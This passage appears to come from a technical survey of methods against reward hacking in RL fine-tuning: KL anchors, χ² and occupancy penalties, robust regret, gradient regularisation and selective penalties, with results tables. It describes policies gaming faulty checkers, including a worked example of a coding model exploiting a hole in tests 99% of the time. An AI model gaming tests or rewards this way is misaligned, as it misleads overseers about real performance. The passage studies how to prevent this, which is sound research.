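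Models lost more of their old skills when KL(original‖trained), measured on the new task, was larger. This divergence explained 96% of the variation in skill loss in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. An anchor normally uses the reverse, KL(trained‖original), which explained 93% in the small experiment.

Their explanation is that reinforcement learning reweights answers the model already gives. If training discards the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in the same proportions, the result is the closest policy to the original that is always correct. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, training with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to this policy. The anchored solution also converges to it as β approaches zero, so in the ideal case an explicit anchor only limits how far the policy moves towards always being correct.

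Two experiments support the explanation. In the first, Shenfeld and colleagues built labels for the image task that were as close as possible to the original model's behaviour, and supervised training on them preserved even more than reinforcement learning did. In the second, a method that learned only from the model's own correct answers behaved like full reinforcement learning, so learning from mistakes was not the cause.

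Newer studies narrow the claim. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) examined distillation, in which a student model learns to match another model. Training the student on its own answers did not consistently protect against forgetting, while a lower learning rate removed most of the forgetting in one setting without hurting accuracy on the task. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) studied a method in which a model learns from its own answers but imitates a copy of itself that has seen extra information. It proves that this method moves the model further from the original than is necessary to reach the same success rate. The tendency to stay close to the original therefore seems to depend on rewarding whole answers, and training a model on its own answers is not enough. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test this tendency on the largest models.

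Staying close to the original model does not protect against a faulty checker. Suppose the original model solves a programming task honestly once in 10,000 attempts and passes by exploiting a hole in the tests once in 100. The closest policy that always passes keeps the same ratio of exploits to honest solutions, so it cheats 99% of the time, and it is only 4.6 nats from the original. An anchor strong enough to prevent the cheating would also prevent the honest solutions, because both earn the same reward.

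A developer who drops the penalty can still record the divergence. The algorithm in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* has no KL term in its objective, but as training goes on it uses the measured KL to set how large a reward-model error to guard against.

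## Choosing what to add to the anchor, or to use in its place

Strengthening the anchor doesn't correct mistakes in the proxy reward, so *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes correcting the reward instead. Other methods keep a penalty but change what it measures or where it applies. Which method helps depends on the kind of error the developer expects.

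### An adversary that changes the scores

The reference in this method puts all its probability on the learned reward function. A KL adversary could not switch to any other reward function, because each has probability zero under the reference and is therefore infinitely far away. The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem. It is the smallest average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into another. Painting one of the urn's 90 balls green moves only 1/90 of the probability from one colour to another, so the new urn is close to the old one even though green used to be impossible. Unlike KL, the Wasserstein distance requires someone to decide how far apart any two outcomes are.

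For rewards, the distance is the total change in score over all possible answers to a prompt. Only average rewards affect a policy's expected performance, so the adversary's choice reduces to any list of scores s with

Σ |s(y) − r(y)| ≤ δ.

The reference policy does not appear here, so changing the score of a very rare answer uses as much of the budget as changing the score of a common one.

Standard robust optimisation would choose the policy with the best worst-case average reward. This method minimises worst-case regret, which is the shortfall from the best policy for the altered scores. It equals

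δ + max over y of { r(y) − δ · π(y) } − E_π[r].

The adversary can maximize regret by using its whole budget to raise the reward of one answer, preferably one that scores well and that the policy seldom gives. Suppose three answers score 3, 2 and 0, and δ = 2. A policy that always gives the first answer has a regret of 1 if the adversary raises the second to 4. Giving the second answer a quarter of the time lowers the worst-case regret to 0.75, the minimum. A policy chosen to maximize the worst-case average reward would split evenly between the first two answers, because it ignores which one the proxy ranks higher. If the true rewards rank all the answers in the same order as the proxy, minimizing worst-case regret always does at least as well as maximizing the worst-case average.

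The regret rule hedges only if δ exceeds the top answer's lead. In the earlier example, the behaviour had a reference probability of 0.05, a score of +10 and a true utility of −10. If we treat it and everything else as two answers, the policy always shows the behaviour when δ is 10 or less. Even with δ = 20, the actual size of the error, it shows the behaviour 75% of the time, for an average true utility of −7.5. Under the KL anchor at β = 5, the figures were 28% and −2.8. The anchor does better because it uses the behaviour's low probability under the reference policy. As δ grows, the regret-minimising policy approaches equal probability for every possible text rather than the reference policy. The criticism of KL therefore applies here too, since hedging among high-scoring answers does not reveal which scores are wrong.

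In practice the algorithm sees only sampled answers. It builds on GRPO, a common training method that compares several answers to the same prompt, and adds a bonus to answers that the adversary would be likely to raise. The budget grows with the measured KL from the reference. An inequality makes this reasonable: for any λ > 0, the average size of the reward error under the policy is at most

(1/λ) · { KL(policy‖reference policy) + ln E_ref[exp(λ · error)] }.

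The second term does not change during training, so the KL is the part a developer can watch.

The experiment trained a half-billion-parameter model against a small reward model and judged it with a larger reward model. The table shows the highest judged improvement over the initial model, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Best judged improvement | KL at that point, nats |
|---|---|---|
| Robust regret | 1.43 | 32 |
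| GRPO | 1.27 | 39 |
| PPO, an older algorithm | 1.20 | 27 |
| Several reward models, minus a charge for disagreement | 1.00 | 36 |
| Worst-case average reward | 0.79 | 33 |

The gain over GRPO is moderate, and the comparison does not include a separately tuned KL penalty, so it does not show that the method beats an anchor. The developers also used the stronger judge to set the initial budget and tune the other settings. Someone without a better judge than the training reward would have to guess δ.

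### A steeper price for rare behaviour

The KL penalty for making rare behaviour common is small. The χ² divergence,

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x) − 1]²,

averages the squared change in the probability ratio, so it rises much faster when something rare becomes common. It belongs to the polynomial family that suits heavy-tailed losses in finance. With a budget of c, it allows a behaviour with reference probability p to reach at most p + √(c · p(1 − p)).

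| Reference probability | Highest probability with KL of 1 nat | Highest probability with χ² of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 96% | 76% |
| one in a thousand | 22% | 3.3% |
| one in a million | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| one in a billion | 5.9% | 0.003% |

There is also a statistical reason to prefer it. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, start from the fact that a reward model's accuracy is known only on answers like the reference policy's. The policy's average error is the reference's average of (probability ratio × error). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

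√(1 + χ²) · (root-mean-square error under the reference).

If that error is 0.1 and χ² is 3, the policy's average error is at most 0.2. The policy that raises the probability of a one-in-a-million behaviour to 9.5% has a KL of only 1 nat, but its χ² is about 9,000. The bound is then 9.5, which is too loose to give any assurance.

Replacing the KL term with β · χ²/2 changes the exponential tilt to a linear one:

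π(y)/π_ref(y) = 1 + [r(y) − λ]/β, or zero where this is negative,

with λ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. This is not simply a stronger anchor. If half the reference's answers are good, with a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0, the linear tilt at β = 0.5 gives only good answers, while KL anchoring stops at 88%. The difference for rare answers goes the other way. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, KL anchoring can multiply a probability by up to exp(20), or about 485 million, and the linear tilt by at most 21. A one-in-a-million flaw with the top score would make up 99.8% of the KL-anchored policy's answers if everything else scored zero, and 0.002% of the other's. A correct solution that rare would stay at 0.002% too, so the penalty is a poor choice where training is supposed to find rare solutions.

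Huang and colleagues use this in χPO, which trains a policy directly on preference comparisons. It changes one line of the standard method, DPO, by replacing the logarithm of the probability ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. This is equivalent to penalizing both χ² and KL divergence, and the KL penalty keeps any answer's probability from reaching zero.

They give an example in which the KL version does poorly at every β. The reference policy gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other 0, each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Everything else is worth 0. There is a fair chance that neither rare answer appears in the comparisons, so the reward model may swap their values. For n = 1,000, a KL-anchored policy with the best possible β earns 0.03 less than always giving the safe answer.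 With a smaller β, the policy gives the overrated answer too often, and with a larger one it gives too many worthless answers. The linear tilt at β = 0.25 earns only 0.001 less than the safe answer.

The general theorem shows that χPO does nearly as well as any policy the reference covers well, given enough comparisons. However, the bound grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and Huang and colleagues know of no way to find the best β from the data. *SquareχPO* (2025) builds on χPO for preference training that must also be robust and private.

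### Penalising where a policy ends up

An insulin controller that gives slightly too little insulin at each step can stay close to the reference policy's actions while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this case to argue for penalising changes in the states a policy visits. It measures these changes by the χ² divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures, which record how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting less.

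They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. In a traffic simulator, for example, higher average speed correlates with shorter journeys as long as cars drive normally. A policy trained on speed alone blocks the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway flows freely but the cars trying to join it never reach their destinations.

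Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, turn the definition into a game. The adversary may pick any true reward whose correlation with the proxy is ρ under the reference. Such a reward consists of ρ times the proxy plus a part unrelated to it, and the adversary makes the unrelated part as low as possible wherever the policy goes. If training raises the proxy by g, the true reward changes by at least

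ρ · g − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − g²),

with both rewards measured in standard deviations under the reference. For ρ = 0.8 and g = 1, the policy is sure to gain 0.20 if χ² is 2, but it may lose 0.24 if χ² is 4. An earlier bound by Laidlaw and colleagues gives 0.19 and −0.25.

This adversary can lower rewards in rare states much further than the one behind KL anchoring. Because it only has to keep the variance fixed, at ρ = 0.8 it can lower the reward of a one-in-a-million state by about 600 standard deviations. The most the KL adversary can lower a reward grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the state's probability under the reference. Neither bound applies to a policy that visits states the reference never does. The correlation doesn't constrain rewards in those states, and Liu and colleagues note that the adversary could make them arbitrarily bad.

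Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in simulations where they knew the true reward. Higher is better in all columns, and values in the first and third are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Glucose | Watering tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
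| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| KL on visited states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| χ² on visited states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |

For glucose, nearly all the improvement comes from applying the penalty to visited states, and the choice between KL and χ² hardly matters. Each figure uses the penalty weight that did best on the true reward, which a real developer could not observe.

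For a chatbot that answers once, the penalties on actions and on visited states coincide. In that setting, with a large reward model used as the true reward, policies trained with the χ² penalty scored 16.94 and those trained with the KL penalty scored 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the reference and 9.16 for training without a penalty. The distinction matters for agents that take many steps, but Laidlaw and colleagues did not test language-model agents. Penalising visited states also requires a second network to distinguish the two policies' states, and its estimates are likely to be worst for states that the reference seldom visits.

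### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Some errors are narrow. A language model that judges mathematics answers may give a wrong one full marks because it contains odd brackets, and mark it down again if the brackets change. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, steer training away from such peaks by maximising

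J − γ · ‖∇J‖²,

where J is the average proxy reward and ∇J is its gradient, which shows how fast J changes as the model's parameters change. The penalty favours flat regions, where a slightly different policy would score about the same. Nothing in it refers to the reference policy.

The argument assumes that similar answers have similar true rewards. Suppose the true rewards of two similar answers differ by at most 0.5, but the reward model puts them 3 apart. The reward model then predicts that raters prefer one of them 95% of the time, when the true figure is at most 62%. A policy on a sharp peak often produces such pairs, so the reward model must be inaccurate there. The proof covers policies that choose a point in a continuous space with normally distributed noise. Language models don't choose their outputs this way, so the case for using the method on text rests on experiments.

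In their experiments on general instructions, Ackermann and colleagues tuned each method separately for each model size. The table shows how often the model's answers beat a fixed set of reference answers.

| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL anchor | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
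| KL anchor with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularisation's advantage over a KL anchor was largest for the largest model, though three sizes are too few to establish a trend. The advantage was larger still when a small language model judged answers to school mathematics problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 37.5% of the test problems before training, 1.9% after training without a penalty, 55.5% with a KL anchor and 67.8% with gradient regularisation. Gradient regularisation adds little computation, since it lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

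Ackermann and colleagues also derive the earlier result that, under ideal training, m resets amount to one anchor with a weight of β/m. On a summarisation task, however, no fixed β matched the resets. A 1-billion-parameter model won 78% of comparisons with resets and 62% with the best fixed anchor. Ackermann and colleagues think that training for a long time between resets lets the policy settle in flatter regions. One of the four models did not benefit, scoring 82.5% without resets and 82.0% with them.

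A reward can also be wrong over a wide, flat region. If raters favour long, confident answers in general, small changes to such an answer will not lower its score, so gradient regularisation gives no protection. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the regularisation could make the problem worse, although they did not see this happen.

### Keeping what the reference could do

The usual anchor does little to stop a policy from dropping the reference's safety warnings. KL(reference‖policy) penalises such omissions heavily, and divergences that do this are called mass-covering. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a milder example. It averages each distribution's KL from the midpoint between them and never exceeds 0.69 nats.

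In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use these measures on tasks with checkable answers. Before training, the model tries each question eight times. Questions it nearly always gets right go into a protected set, along with the model's correct answers. During training, the penalty applies only to that set, and the model learns from the reward on all the other questions without an anchor. The stored answers replace the reference policy, so it no longer has to run during training.

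They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write database queries, then tested it on the same kind of query, on an unfamiliar set of databases, and on mathematics. All figures are percentages of questions solved, with the model given 8 to 64 attempts at each mathematics question.

| Training | Familiar queries, one attempt | Familiar queries, 16 attempts | Unfamiliar databases, 16 attempts | Mathematics |
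|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| KL(policy‖reference) | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| KL(reference‖policy) | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

The usual anchor kept more variety on familiar queries than no penalty did, but lost the most mathematical ability. This fits poorly with what Shenfeld and colleagues found, which is that reinforcement learning without a KL term preserves nearly all older skills. Allowing many attempts may explain part of the difference, because it reveals the loss of solutions that the original model found only occasionally.

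Some of the benefit may come from applying the penalty only to easy questions and not from the choice of divergence. When Li and colleagues applied both the reward and the Jensen–Shannon penalty to every question, the score with 16 attempts rose to 76.6%, above the original model's, but the score with one attempt fell to 57.4%. So a broader penalty preserves more of what the original model could do, but the model learns less from training. Mass-covering penalties also do little to stop new behaviour, so a developer who worries about both losing old behaviour and gaining new behaviour needs a penalty in each direction.

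### Penalising only doubtful answers

An ordinary anchor restrains answers whose reward is accurate as much as those whose reward is wrong. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which trains models that generate images from text, applies the KL penalty only where the reward looks unreliable. For each image, it takes the share of the batch that the image beats on the training reward and subtracts the average share it beats on two other reward models. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward and an average of 30% on the other two gets 0.65. The penalty applies to roughly the 10% of images with the largest differences. GARDO also resets the reference from time to time and gives larger rewards to good images that differ from the rest.

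One task was to render legible text, and the other was to follow instructions about objects, such as their number and position. A model of human preferences that was not used in training rated the images.

| Training | Text accuracy | Image rating | Object accuracy | Image rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| KL on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
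| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

GARDO matched training without a penalty on the training reward and lost little or no image quality. Penalising every image preserved quality better but slowed learning. In another test, models trained to draw one to nine objects had to draw ten. GARDO succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 28% for training without a penalty and 9% for a strong KL penalty on every image.

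These results do not isolate the effect of the selective penalty, because even the simplest version tested also used resets. On the object task, that version scored 8.61 for image quality, so the reward for variety also contributed. The method depends on other reward models making different mistakes from the training reward, so it misses any bias they share with it.

### Errors and methods compared

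In the table, "proof" means a theorem under the assumptions described above, "test" means a measured improvement, and a dash means neither. Mass-covering penalties include KL(reference‖policy) and Jensen–Shannon.

| Error | Robust regret | χ² on answers | χ² on visited states | Gradient regularisation | Mass-covering penalties | GARDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward is inaccurate | proof, test | proof, test | proof, test | test | — | test (images) |
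| Rare behaviour scores too highly | proof, for errors within δ | proof | proof, test | test | — | — |
| Small changes add up over many steps | — | — | proof, test | — | — | — |
| Similar answers get very different scores | — | — | — | proof (not for text), test | — | — |
| Reward omits a harm | — | — | proof if the proxy still correlates, test | — | — | — |
| Training removes behaviour the reference had | — | — | — | — | test | test (variety of images) |
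| Reference misjudges a new situation | — | — | — | — | — | — |

The last row is empty because these methods either take the reference policy as given or don't use one. Cohen and colleagues designed their cautious imitator for the error in that row. None of the six methods removes heavy-tailed scores, but capping the reward deals with them, and a developer can combine a cap with any of the six.
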